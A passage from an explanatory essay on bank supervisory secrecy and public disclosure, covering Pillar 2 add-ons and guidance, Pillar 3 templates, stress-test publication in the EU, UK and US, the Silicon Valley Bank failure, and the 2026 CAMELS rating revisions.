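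Supervisors check the public figures mainly against those in banks' confidential returns. This should catch copying errors and selective reporting, but not a mistake that a bank makes in both places. Descriptions in the tables usually have no counterpart in the returns, so someone has to read them. The Italian supervisor reads them and also collects banks' internal rules on what counts as confidential, which should make it easier to spot a bank that too readily omits information on grounds of confidentiality.

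The French supervisor looks further into a bank's controls only if it finds a problem with the data or the timing. It reported no serious findings in three years and reduced its checks in 2025. That may mean French banks' reports are good, although a light check would also produce few findings. The EBA judged that most of the supervisors had implemented most of the requirements, and it will review all its recommendations again in two years.

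### Reports that computers can read

Most banks publish their Pillar 3 reports only as PDF files, as the Basel Committee noted when it opened its consultation in December 2025. To compare the CET1 ratios of 50 banks, an analyst may have to extract them from 50 documents. DIS currently only encourages banks to discuss a common electronic format with their supervisors.

Under the Basel Committee's proposal, banks would have to provide at least 60 of the 67 forms that contain figures in a standard machine-readable format. Anyone could retrieve the data for free without logging in, and reuse it if they credited the source. Each country would choose whether its banks publish the files on their own websites or send them to a central database like the one the EBA already runs. Each figure would have a standard code, so software could find the same row of KM1 for any bank.

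The codes wouldn't make banks' figures fully comparable, because countries calculate risk-weighted assets somewhat differently, and the Committee accepts that this will continue. Banks would also keep publishing PDFs, which would still contain most of the descriptions and commentaries. A bank's reasons for withholding a figure belong in the commentary, so an analyst who used only the data files could easily miss them.

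The Committee doesn't propose to change the assurance rules. Banks would remain responsible for the accuracy of their data and would have to provide an email address for reporting problems. The address could lead to some extra checking by outsiders, if people use the reports.

Comments closed on 5 March 2026. In a joint response, GFMA, a trade association for large financial firms, and two other industry bodies supported the aim and the phased approach. They warned from experience with regulatory reporting that different interpretations lead to fragmentation and unnecessary cost. The Committee planned to publish the final standard at the end of 2026 and to apply it to reporting dates from 1 January 2029. It hadn't decided whether to host a global database itself. No final standard seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

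## Where does the line run when a confidential requirement affects investors?

A confidential Pillar 2 add-on can cost investors money, because a binding add-on raises the capital level below which the bank's payouts are restricted. Investors who know only the common minimum and buffers may then expect payouts that the bank isn't allowed to make.

Holders of additional tier 1 bonds have the most reason to care. These bonds are one of the weaker kinds of capital, and a bank can cancel their coupons without defaulting. Below the threshold it may have to cancel some, and it doesn't make up the missed payments later. The size of the add-on is a confidential finding, but a buyer needs to know it to price the bond.

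### Leaving the choice to banks

The Basel Committee's *Overview of Pillar 2 supervisory review practices and approaches* (2019) describes supervisory practice in its member countries and treats disclosure by banks as a key area of Pillar 2, so disclosure isn't only a Pillar 3 matter. Because the Pillar 2 text doesn't specify who may learn the size of an add-on, a supervisor can publish it, forbid the bank to reveal it, or let the bank decide.

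If supervisors let banks choose whether to publish their add-ons, most banks may end up publishing them. When a bank's competitors have all published theirs, investors may assume that the bank is hiding a high one, which gives it a reason to publish too. This pressure is probably stronger for binding add-ons, since they affect what the bank can pay out.

### A template that reveals the threshold

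In December 2018, the Basel Committee partly addressed the problem of confidential capital add-ons by introducing Template CDC ("capital distribution constraints"). Once a year, the template shows the CET1 ratio at which restrictions on distributions begin, including any Pillar 2 requirement the bank must meet with CET1, next to the bank's actual CET1 ratio. The Committee wanted investors to be able to judge the risk of cancelled coupons, and hoped this would make prices more accurate and markets steadier.

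The template gives two versions of the threshold. In the Committee's illustration, a bank has a CET1 ratio of 10% and no add-on. Its threshold in the first version is 7%, the 4.5% minimum plus the 2.5% buffer. But the bank has too little additional tier 1 capital to reach the 6% minimum for tier 1, so it fills the gap with CET1 worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets. It can't also count that CET1 towards its buffer, so the restrictions begin at 8%. Someone who saw only the first version would think the bank had three percentage points to spare when it had two.

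The largest global banks also report the leverage ratio at which restrictions begin. A bank that is already under restrictions has to describe them.

The Committee doesn't explain why it let national supervisors decide whether banks must complete template CDC, but secrecy may be one reason. Anyone can subtract the common minimum and buffers from a published threshold to find the CET1 part of the add-on, so a supervisor who forbids banks to publish add-ons can't also require the template as it stands. Making the template compulsory would in effect have ended the secrecy of binding add-ons, which the Pillar 2 text leaves in place.

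### How the EU split the add-on

The ECB took over supervision of the euro area's large banks in November 2014. At first it gave each bank a single CET1 ratio to meet, and outsiders often couldn't tell what that ratio was or how it affected payouts. In December 2015 the EBA issued an opinion on how add-ons count towards the distribution threshold, and asked supervisors to consider making banks publish the relevant requirement, or at least not to discourage them from doing so.

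A few weeks later, in February 2016, investors began to worry that Deutsche Bank might be unable to pay the coupons on its additional tier 1 bonds. Prices of similar bonds fell across Europe. The immediate worry was whether Deutsche Bank had enough distributable profits and reserves, but uncertainty about the thresholds added to the concern.

In its 2016 review the ECB split the add-on into the P2R and the P2G. Only the binding P2R counts towards the distribution threshold. The EU wrote the split into law in 2019. The ECB began publishing a list of individual banks' P2Rs in January 2020, and since June 2021 large banks have had to publish their own P2R and the kinds of capital that must cover it. The EU's version of KM1 has extra rows for the P2R, and row 12 shows the CET1 left after the bank meets both the common minimum and the P2R.

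For the P2G, lawmakers chose a middle course. EU law neither obliges banks to publish it nor stops supervisors from asking them to.

Banks now tend to announce their P2R within days of hearing from the ECB, some weeks before the ECB publishes its own summary. In October 2026 the Italian bank Banco BPM reported that its P2R for 2027 would stay at 2.25% and that its CET1 requirement would be 9.53%, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Banco Bpm*. Its CET1 ratio at the end of June was 14.02%. The report doesn't mention any P2G, so readers can work out Banco BPM's margin over its requirement but not over what the ECB expects of it.

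The published P2R has also become something of a public grade. In il Giornale's *Bce, promosse le banche Ue. Le italiane in prima fila* (2026), the general manager of Credem, another Italian bank, expresses great pride in its P2R of 1.4%, which Credem describes as the lowest in Italy. The ECB bases the P2R partly on its confidential scores, so outsiders can guess at a bank's score from an unusually high or low P2R. They can't be sure, because banks with the same score can have different P2Rs.

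### One bank seen from both sides

Suppose the ECB gives the invented bank a P2R of 2% and a P2G of 1%. At least three quarters of a P2R must be tier 1 capital, and at least three quarters of that must be CET1, which gives the 56.25% share. The common minimum has the same proportion, since 4.5% of the 8% must be CET1. The bank therefore needs CET1 worth 1.125% of its risk-weighted assets for the P2R. Suppose it has issued enough weaker capital to cover the rest.

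| Layer | CET1, as % of risk-weighted assets | Running total | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum | 4.5% | 4.5% | Everyone |
| CET1 part of the P2R | 1.125% | 5.625% | Everyone, because the bank must publish it |
| Conservation buffer (the usual 2.5%) | 2.5% | 8.125% | Everyone |
| P2G | 1% | 9.125% | The bank and its supervisor, unless the bank discloses it |

Suppose losses reduce the bank's CET1 to €4.5 billion, which is 9.0% of its €50 billion of risk-weighted assets. Investors compare this ratio with the public threshold of 8.125% and see a margin of €437.5 million, while the supervisor compares it with 9.125% and sees a shortfall of €62.5 million.

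At a capital ratio of 9.0%, no automatic restriction applies, and the coupons are as safe as they look. If the ratio fell to 8.0%, the bank would be in the top quarter of its buffer and could pay out at most 60% of its recent profits. In the bottom quarter, below 6.25%, it could pay out nothing.

Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) affects investors less visibly. The ECB doesn't automatically punish a bank that falls below it, but looks at the reasons and may ask for a plan to rebuild capital. The bank might then cut its dividend to keep more of its profits. Shareholders would see the smaller dividend without knowing that the supervisor had been pressing for more capital.

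The KM1 example assumes that the invented bank had no weaker capital to spare, so the whole 2% P2R came out of its CET1. On that assumption, the real threshold would be 9.0% and the bank would have no margin. Template CDC would show this in its second version of the threshold.

### The dispute over P2G

Securities law complicates the secrecy of the P2G. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a company with traded securities must promptly publish any inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to affect the securities' price significantly. A company can delay publication for a legitimate reason, but only if the delay doesn't mislead the public and the information stays confidential.

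In guidelines updated in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority considers a bank's Pillar 2 requirement (P2R) highly likely to be inside information. It says Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) may be too, depending on the bank, for example if the bank's capital is so far below its P2G that it might have to raise more, or if the P2G differs from what the market expects.

The invented bank's shortfall of €62.5 million probably wouldn't meet this test, since the bank could make it up from profits. With a P2G of 3%, though, the supervisor would expect a ratio of 11.125%, and the bank would be about €1.1 billion short. It would be hard to argue that investors had no right to know. So the same kind of figure can be confidential at one bank while another must publish it, and the bank's own lawyers have to decide first which rule applies.

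The main argument for keeping the P2G private is that publication would defeat its purpose. The ECB wants banks to hold this extra capital in good times and use it in bad ones. If analysts knew the figure, they might add it to the threshold and mark down any bank that fell below the total. Banks would then treat the guidance as a requirement and keep a further margin on top. Some would probably cut lending in a recession rather than be seen below the total.

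In March 2020 the ECB publicly told all its banks that they could temporarily operate below their Pillar 2 guidance (P2G). Investors knew about this change but not most banks' figures. The banks' average CET1 ratio rose that year. This might mean that banks are reluctant to use such capital even when the P2G is private, in which case secrecy achieves less than its defenders hope. But the ECB had also asked banks to suspend dividends, and governments absorbed many of the pandemic's losses, so banks had less need to use the capital.

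However, investors will estimate a bank's Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) anyway. The ECB publishes the average P2G and the main features of how it derives the guidance from stress tests. If investors guess that a bank's P2G is high, the bank may suffer even if the real figure is low.

Some banks choose to disclose their P2G. Artea bankas (2025), a Lithuanian bank, announced both its P2R of 2.55% and its P2G of 1.75% for 2026. Its P2G was well above the average, so banks don't disclose only flattering figures. KBC, a much larger Belgian bank, announced a P2R of 1.95% and a P2G of 1.00% in October 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *KBC's Q2 CET1 Ratio Stood 3.46 Percentage Points Above ECB Requirement* (2026). The headline compares KBC's CET1 ratio of 14.4% with a requirement of 10.94%, and the P2G appears to come on top of that requirement. If so, readers can work out that KBC was about 2.5 points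 above what the ECB expects, a calculation they can't make for Banco BPM.

If a bank repeatedly fails to follow its private Pillar 2 guidance (P2G), EU law allows the supervisor to impose a binding add-on instead, which the bank would then have to publish.

### What the ECB publishes about all banks together

EU secrecy law lets supervisors disclose their findings in aggregate, and the ECB does so every autumn. In its results for 2026, the ECB (2025) gave the following averages, as percentages of risk-weighted assets:

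| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 part of the P2R | about 1.2% | 1.2% |
| P2G | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| All CET1 requirements and guidance | about 11.2% | 11.2% |

Without the P2G, the average for 2026 is about 10.1%. The banks' actual CET1 ratio averaged 16.1% in mid-2025, far above the 2026 average with or without the P2G, so the difference between the public threshold and the private expectation had little practical effect for the typical bank. The difference matters for weaker banks, but investors can't identify those banks from an average.

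In more detailed results, the ECB (2025) put total capital requirements and guidance at 15.6%, including a P2R of around 2.1%. For six banks, the P2R included an extra 0.16 percentage points on average for leveraged finance (lending to companies that already have a lot of debt).

The ECB (2026) described its requirements for 2027 as broadly stable. The average for CET1 rises from 11.2% to 11.3%, as il Giornale reported, and the average for total capital is 15.7%. The CET1 part of the P2R stays at 1.2%. The newspaper calls the 11.3% a requirement, but the ECB's 11.2% for 2026 includes guidance, so the new figure presumably does too. All 108 banks in the review already had more capital than they needed.

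This distinction is easy to miss in news coverage. Il Giornale notes that Intesa Sanpaolo's CET1 ratio of 13.1% is more than three points above its 2027 minimum of 10.01%. If Intesa's P2G were equal to the 2026 average of 1.1%, its margin over the ECB's expectation would be about two points, which would still be comfortable but a third smaller than the reported one.

The ECB also publishes averages of its most sensitive findings. The average overall score stayed at 2.5 in 2026, on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). In 2025 a quarter of the banks scored in the weakest categories, but the ECB doesn't name them. It also reports its orders to fix weaknesses without naming the banks. It issued these orders to 78 banks in 2026, 22 fewer than the year before.

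Aggregation protects individual banks' confidentiality less when a problem is common. Il Giornale reports that 92% of the banks had shortcomings in cybersecurity and the management of outside suppliers. An investor who owns shares in any of them can be fairly confident that the finding applies to that bank, but can't tell how serious the shortcomings are.

### Stress tests in the EU, the UK and the US

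Stress tests are the main case in which supervisors publish results about named banks. Investors may react to the results, and supervisors use them to decide how much capital each bank needs. The three systems publish much the same test results but differ on whether to publish the resulting capital figure.

Every two years the EBA publishes detailed results for each of the largest EU banks, including projected losses and the CET1 ratio in each year of a hypothetical recession. The ECB tests other large euro-area banks at the same time but publishes less detail about them. No bank formally passes or fails. The ECB then groups banks by how much CET1 they lose and uses a range for each group as the starting point for the P2G. Supervisors adjust the figure for each bank, so outsiders can only estimate a bank's P2G.

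The Bank of England publishes the lowest CET1 ratio that each of the biggest UK lenders reaches in the Bank's stress test, next to the ratio it wants that lender to stay above. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, sets a binding capital add-on called Pillar 2A, and the large banks publish it. The PRA also sets a PRA buffer, based partly on the stress test, and expects banks to keep its size confidential. Some of the buffer can reflect the PRA's view that a bank has weak governance or risk management, so investors could learn from a published buffer what the PRA thinks of the bank's managers.

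The Federal Reserve discloses the most. It publishes stress-test results for each large American bank and then announces the bank's stress capital buffer. Under the formula it adopted in 2020, this buffer equals the fall in the CET1 ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. If the invented bank's ratio fell from 12% to 9% and its planned dividends came to 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 3.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a threshold of 8.0%, which anyone could look up.

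Banks can dispute the result, and the outcome of the dispute is also public. In 2025 Morgan Stanley asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider its buffer, and the Federal Reserve lowered it from 5.1% to 4.3%. The Federal Reserve had disclosed much less about the models behind the test. Banking groups sued over this in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and future scenarios for comment.

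| | Euro area | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-test results for named large banks | Public | Public | Public |
| Buffer or guidance based on the test | P2G, public only if the bank discloses it | PRA buffer, confidential | Stress capital buffer, public |
| Does falling below it trigger automatic limits on payouts? | No | No | Yes |
| Supervisors' scores for named banks | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |

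In these three systems, whether a figure is published depends mostly on whether it triggers automatic limits on payouts. The P2R, Pillar 2A and the stress capital buffer help set a distribution threshold, and all are public. The P2G and the PRA buffer are expectations about the same kind of risk, and supervisors leave them out of the compulsory disclosures. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because investors can see the rules that will be applied to them and supervisors keep some room for judgement. But the Basel framework doesn't oblige other countries to draw it there, because template CDC is optional.

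The American ratings fit the pattern less well, because they too can affect investors. A company that owns banks can use the wider powers of a financial holding company, such as owning a securities or insurance business, only if its supervisors consider it and its banks well managed. If a rating drops too far, the company normally has to sign an agreement with the Federal Reserve to correct the problem. Until it has corrected the problem, it needs permission to expand into new activities or make certain acquisitions. The agreement is usually confidential, so shareholders may first suspect something when the company stops buying other firms.

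## Does confidentiality make supervision work better?

Secrecy can cost investors money, so supervisors need good reasons for it. They usually argue that banks are franker in private and that publishing a bad rating could bring down a bank that supervisors might have repaired. Economists have added several other reasons. Much of the case is theoretical because supervisors rarely publish their ratings, which leaves little to compare the secret ones with.

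### Frankness

An examiner can demand a bank's loan files, but not a loan officer's private doubts about a borrower. Some important facts never reach the files. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), by Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, gives an example. Banks now need capital against credit lines they have committed to provide. Some banks reportedly offer lines that are formally uncommitted, while informally assuring customers that the money will be there. Banks don't formally report these lines to regulators, so supervisors have to find out about them from inside the bank.

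In 2008 Edward Simpson Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, modeled the argument for confidentiality. A bank knows more about its condition than its supervisor does and has some choice about how much to reveal. If the supervisor will publish what it learns, a weak bank that tells the truth pays more to borrow, so it has a stronger reason to misreport. The supervisor then has to check more or impose harsher penalties to get the same information, and disclosure could leave both the supervisor and the public knowing less.

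The argument that confidentiality makes banks franker is a stronger reason to keep what they tell supervisors private than to keep supervisors' ratings private. A supervisor could publish a rating and keep the conversations private, but a bank whose rating drops just after a frank meeting will probably be less frank at the next one. Banks also have other reasons to be truthful, since knowingly lying to a federal examiner is a crime in the US. It is hard to measure how much confidentiality increases frankness, because a bank that keeps quiet leaves no record of what it would have said.

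### Runs and soft ratings

Suppose the invented bank's supervisor publishes a bad rating, and depositors withdraw €30 billion in a few days. The bank sells its €20 billion of government bonds at full price. It has to raise the other €10 billion by selling loans quickly, and buyers who can't check the loans offer 60% of their value. The bank therefore sells loans worth €16.7 billion and loses €6.7 billion, more than its €6 billion of CET1. It could have survived if everyone had stayed, but each large depositor who left acted sensibly, because those who waited risked losing money.

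During the Depression, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US government agency, lent to struggling banks in confidence until Congress began releasing their names in August 1932. Sriya Anbil's *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (2018) found that banks on the published lists lost 5–7% more of their deposits than other borrowers. The US had no federal deposit insurance then, so most depositors had more to fear than they would today. A supervisor can also delay publishing a rating.

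A related worry is that if ratings were public, a supervisor who expected a bad rating to cause a run would avoid giving one. The bank would then also escape other consequences of a low CAMELS rating, which Tarullo notes include higher deposit insurance premiums and a duty to seek approval for new directors and senior managers.

Publication would also create an opposite pressure, toward strictness, because a supervisor looks foolish when a bank fails a month after getting a good grade. Confidentiality doesn't guarantee strictness. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared state and federal examiners, who take turns examining many American banks. Federal examiners downgraded the banks about twice as often, even though both groups' ratings were confidential.

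### Effects on investors and other banks

Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra (2014) describe several drawbacks of publishing stress-test results, and their reasoning also applies to supervisory ratings. An analyst who can read a bank's official rating for free has less reason to pay for research. Share and bond prices then mostly reflect the supervisor's opinion. This hurts supervisors too, because they watch those prices for signs of trouble they have missed.

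The objection is stronger for verdicts than for data, because a published grade replaces some of an analyst's work, while a published breakdown of a bank's loans gives the analyst more to work with. The split between Pillar 2 and Pillar 3 roughly follows this distinction.

Disclosure can also prevent banks from sharing risk, an argument that goes back to a 1971 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, which wasn't about banks. Nobody can insure a house against fire once everyone knows which houses will burn. Similarly, suppose two banks each have €0.7 billion of capital to spare, and one of them is about to lose €1 billion, but neither knows which. If they agree beforehand to split the loss, each loses €0.5 billion and both survive. If the supervisor first announces which bank will lose the money, the other has no reason to agree, and the bank with the loss fails.

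The example assumes that the banks are equally ignorant, which is often untrue. If a bank already knows it will lose €1 billion, it will be keen to sign, which should put the other bank off. Healthy banks may then refuse to deal with anyone. Goldstein and Leitner model both effects in *Stress tests and information disclosure* (2018). In their model, a supervisor should disclose nothing in normal times, but when banks look weak enough for this kind of trade to stop, some disclosure is necessary to restart it. So the theory of risk-sharing supports some discretion, but not permanent silence.

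### Do ratings contain anything investors lack?

If investors already knew everything in a confidential rating, keeping it secret would protect nothing. Researchers with access to the ratings have tested this.

Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) compared supervisors' and markets' assessments of large American bank holding companies between 1989 and 1992 to see which better predicted later changes in bad loans, capital and earnings. For supervisors, they used BOPEC ratings, which were the equivalent of CAMELS for companies that own banks. Share prices and bond ratings generally did better than the supervisors, unless the supervisors had inspected the company recently. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had information that was useful to the other.

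A recent examination seems to uncover information that investors don't yet have. DeYoung, Flannery, Lang and Sorescu (2001) studied bonds issued by large American banking companies between 1989 and 1995, and found that examination ratings contained information that took several months to show up fully in bond prices. It was more often bad news than good, presumably because banks announce their good news themselves. But the information goes out of date. Cole and Gunther (1998) studied bank failures in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and found that once an examination was more than about two quarters old, a statistical model using public accounts usually predicted a bank's survival better than the examination rating did.

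The months before a bank's bad news reaches bond prices support arguments both for and against confidentiality. The bank can use that time to fix its problems, but investors who buy its bonds in the meantime pay too much. Publishing an old rating does little harm, but it also gives investors little information.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) found that banks that get more of the Federal Reserve's attention because they are the largest in their district hold safer loans than similar banks elsewhere and grow no more slowly. This is good evidence that confidential supervision can work, but it doesn't settle whether secrecy improves supervision, because all the banks in the study were supervised confidentially. Tarullo adds that most broad studies of this sort come from researchers affiliated with a federal banking agency, since they can see the confidential ratings. Outsiders would struggle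 to repeat the work.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Tarullo begins his account with the bank's growth, which had quadrupled its size in a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, against roughly 45% across the industry. It had put much of the money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Under the rules for a bank of its size, losses on these bonds didn't reduce its regulatory capital unless it sold them, so its capital ratios stayed well above the minimum. It reported equity of $15 billion at the end of 2022, but with its securities valued at market prices, its equity was about minus $3 billion.

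The Federal Reserve had been privately criticising the bank for over a year.

| Date | What the Federal Reserve knew or did | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issues six findings on how SVB manages liquidity risk | Rapid growth |
| May 2022 | Issues three more, on risk management and board oversight | Falling bond prices |
| July–August 2022 | Learns that SVB has failed its own liquidity stress test; rates its governance and controls deficient, which restricts its expansion | No announcement of either |
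| November 2022 | Issues a finding on how SVB models interest-rate risk; plans a downgrade | Accounts showing bonds worth about $16 billion less than their book value |
| 8 March 2023 | – | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and tries to raise capital |

Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March.

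The public first learned of the findings on 28 March, when Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described some of them to the Senate. On 28 April the Fed published the full account in a review led by Barr, along with many of the supervisors' letters to the bank. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. According to a passage of the review quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, supervisors had also spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement. They hadn't delivered it when the bank collapsed.

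SVB's failure counts against the claim that secrecy gives a bank time to repair itself. The bank had sixteen months between the first liquidity findings and its collapse, and it used some of that time to make its problems look smaller. When its own models gave unfavourable results, it changed the assumptions. It also dropped its hedges against rising interest rates and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. Shareholders and depositors couldn't press the managers about findings they didn't know about, and the supervisors who wrote the findings didn't press hard enough.

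Whether publication would have helped is much less clear. The losses on the bonds were already in the published accounts, and few depositors reacted. Publishing the ratings might even have reassured them, because in August 2022 the supervisors still judged that the bank's capital broadly met expectations. Tarullo finds that the supervisors concentrated on SVB's process for managing liquidity risk and seem to have underestimated the danger in its bonds. The public didn't know that supervisors thought the bank was badly run and wasn't fixing its problems. If investors had known this in August 2022, they might have forced SVB to raise capital while it still could. But because so many deposits were uninsured, the same news might have brought the run forward by seven months.

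### Who checks the supervisor?

Tarullo observes that the public usually sees how a bank was supervised only after it has failed. Since 1991, the supervising agency's inspector general has had to investigate any failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a material amount. Most of these banks are small, so the reports on SVB and two other banks that failed the same spring gave the public nearly its first look at how supervisors handle larger ones.

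Such reports are a biased sample, as Tarullo acknowledges. They cover only failures, and decisions that seemed reasonable at the time look bad in hindsight. They also include little about discussions among supervisors, so a reader often can't tell whether a superior overruled a junior examiner who had spotted a problem.

Official reviews of SVB have also disagreed. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review blamed very poor management, weakened regulation, and lax supervision by officials unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023). The law firm Davis Polk called that review essentially a self-assessment by supervisory staff, done under extreme time pressure. The firm preferred the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which emphasised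 SVB's concentrated customer base and its managers' pursuit of growth without adequate controls.

The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes the 2023 review as hurried and limited in scope. The Fed hired a consulting firm, Starling, to carry out the new review. Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, announced the first results on 18 September 2026 (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reported that staff "knew, or should have known" of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and it wasn't clear who could make decisions.

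This finding complicates the argument about soft ratings. These examiners were already cautious even though almost nobody outside would have seen a mistake. Publishing their ratings would make a wrong downgrade more embarrassing, but it would also expose an examiner who had known about a problem for a year without acting. I don't see how theory alone could show which fear would be stronger.

The new review also contradicts the 2023 review, which counted weakened regulation among the reasons for the failure. Bowman said that the looser rules adopted after a 2018 law didn't cause the supervisors' delays. Outsiders can check the 2023 conclusions against the supervisory letters released with them, but they can't check the 2026 conclusions this way because the Federal Reserve hasn't published Starling's full report. Starling told Once that it couldn't share the report without its client's permission.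 The preliminary findings mostly assess three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026).

With the report unpublished, critics have questioned the motives behind it. In June 2026 a group of senators wrote to Bowman that Starling appeared to be deeply connected to Randal Quarles, who led the loosening of the rules as an earlier vice chair (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Starling's investigator promised "facts, not politics". Senator Elizabeth Warren called the results "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". Publishing the report wouldn't end the dispute, but it would let both sides argue about its contents as well as motives.

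The Federal Reserve is already acting on the findings. Examiners must now send senior officials monthly reports of unresolved concerns, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Bowman has also cut the supervision division by about 30% and cited the review in testimony about restructuring it, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

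Secrecy can also hide capture, where a supervisor comes to serve the banks it oversees. SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB, until the day SVB failed. Reserve bank directors don't take part in supervision, and the official reviews didn't blame the connection for the failure, but it looked very bad. More recently, senators asked Bowman about reports that she may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. The reports may be wrong, but even if they were right, outsiders couldn't tell whether the examiners had been unfair to the banks or had found real problems, because the examiners' findings are secret.

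Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks, and found none, which is somewhat reassuring. Differences in resources and in concern for the local economy explained the leniency better. They could test this only because they had access to the confidential ratings.

### The 2026 changes to CAMELS

American regulators are now rewriting the rating system for the first time since 1996. More than 8,500 banks and credit unions receive these ratings, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the regulators agree common examination standards, published its proposal in May. It analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the grade for management had influenced the overall rating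 more than any other component, particularly in recent years (FFIEC, 2026). Banks had complained about this.

Under the proposal, examiners would stop giving management special consideration in the overall rating. They would generally give management a 3 or worse only if weak risk management created a material financial risk, although unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets or serious breaches of the law could also justify a low grade. They would no longer consider the management team's depth, its succession plans, or how well it responds to recommendations from auditors and supervisors.

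SVB had no chief risk officer for months and had 31 findings outstanding, so both of the deleted factors would have counted against it. This supports the argument in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (Rossi, 2026) that less scrutiny of management would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future trouble. However, SVB's supervisors did criticise its management, and the main thing they missed was the financial risk. Under the proposal, examiners would explicitly look at a bank's exposure to interest-rate volatility, which was the problem with SVB's bonds.

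The banking industry wants regulators to go further by limiting downgrades more sharply and possibly dropping the management grade, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all object that nobody has said exactly what "material financial risk" means. A vague threshold may give an examiner who already fears being wrong one more reason to wait.

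On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC announced the final version, which keeps the basic structure and focuses the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's condition. Each agency still has to adopt it. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the old system until then, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

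FFIEC says the changes will make the ratings more transparent and increase public confidence in supervisors. The transparency is mainly for banks, which will have a clearer idea of what examiners look for. The public still won't see individual banks' ratings, and totals are hard to interpret without them. According to *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026), the Federal Reserve considered about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets well managed in its latest report, a sharp rise from 2024. Some of those banks may have improved, but the Federal Reserve had also changed its separate rating system for large banks in late 2025, so that a company with one grade of "deficient-1", the milder of the two failing grades, could still count as well managed. SVB's parent company had one such grade in August 2022.

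## Does public disclosure discipline banks?

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors kept their findings private, so investors had to judge the bank by what it published. Pillar 3 assumes that investors can do this and that their judgement makes banks safer. For that to work, a bank has to publish information that bears on its real risks, people with money at stake have to read and understand it, and managers have to respond when those people sell their shares or ask for higher interest. The managers' response is the hardest of these conditions to find evidence for. In a 2000 paper, the economists Robert Bliss and Mark Flannery treated it as a separate matter, because investors can judge a bank correctly without changing anything it does.

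### What the failed banks left out

*Bank Financial Disclosures* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covers the 2021 and 2022 annual reports of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. These were the three large American banks that failed in spring 2023. Annual reports are separate from Pillar 3 reports but have many of the same readers. Each bank told investors that it set limits on its interest-rate or liquidity risk. Each broke at least one of its limits in 2021 or 2022, and none disclosed this.

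Banks usually measure interest-rate risk by how a change in rates would affect their net interest income and their economic value of equity. Net interest income is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays. Economic value of equity is the present value of what the bank expects to receive on its assets minus the present value of what it expects to pay on its debts. Suppose the invented bank's €20 billion of government bonds pay a fixed 2% for ten years, and market rates rise from 2% to 4%. The bonds still bring in €0.4 billion a year, but they are now worth about €3.2 billion less, a loss equal to more than half of the bank's CET1.

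First Republic published only its income forecast, which showed that higher rates would raise its profits. Its unpublished economic-value results exceeded the bank's limits from the second quarter of 2022 and showed negative equity in some scenarios. The board discussed the breaches and decided to do nothing. Silicon Valley Bank published both measures for 2021 but left out economic value the following year.

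GAO compared these reports with those of four other banks, drawn at random from a group whose share prices had also fallen sharply that spring. One of the four disclosed that it had slightly exceeded a limit on economic value and explained why it had chosen not to act. It was still operating when GAO did its study. This is only one case, but it suggests that a bank can disclose a small breach without starting a run.

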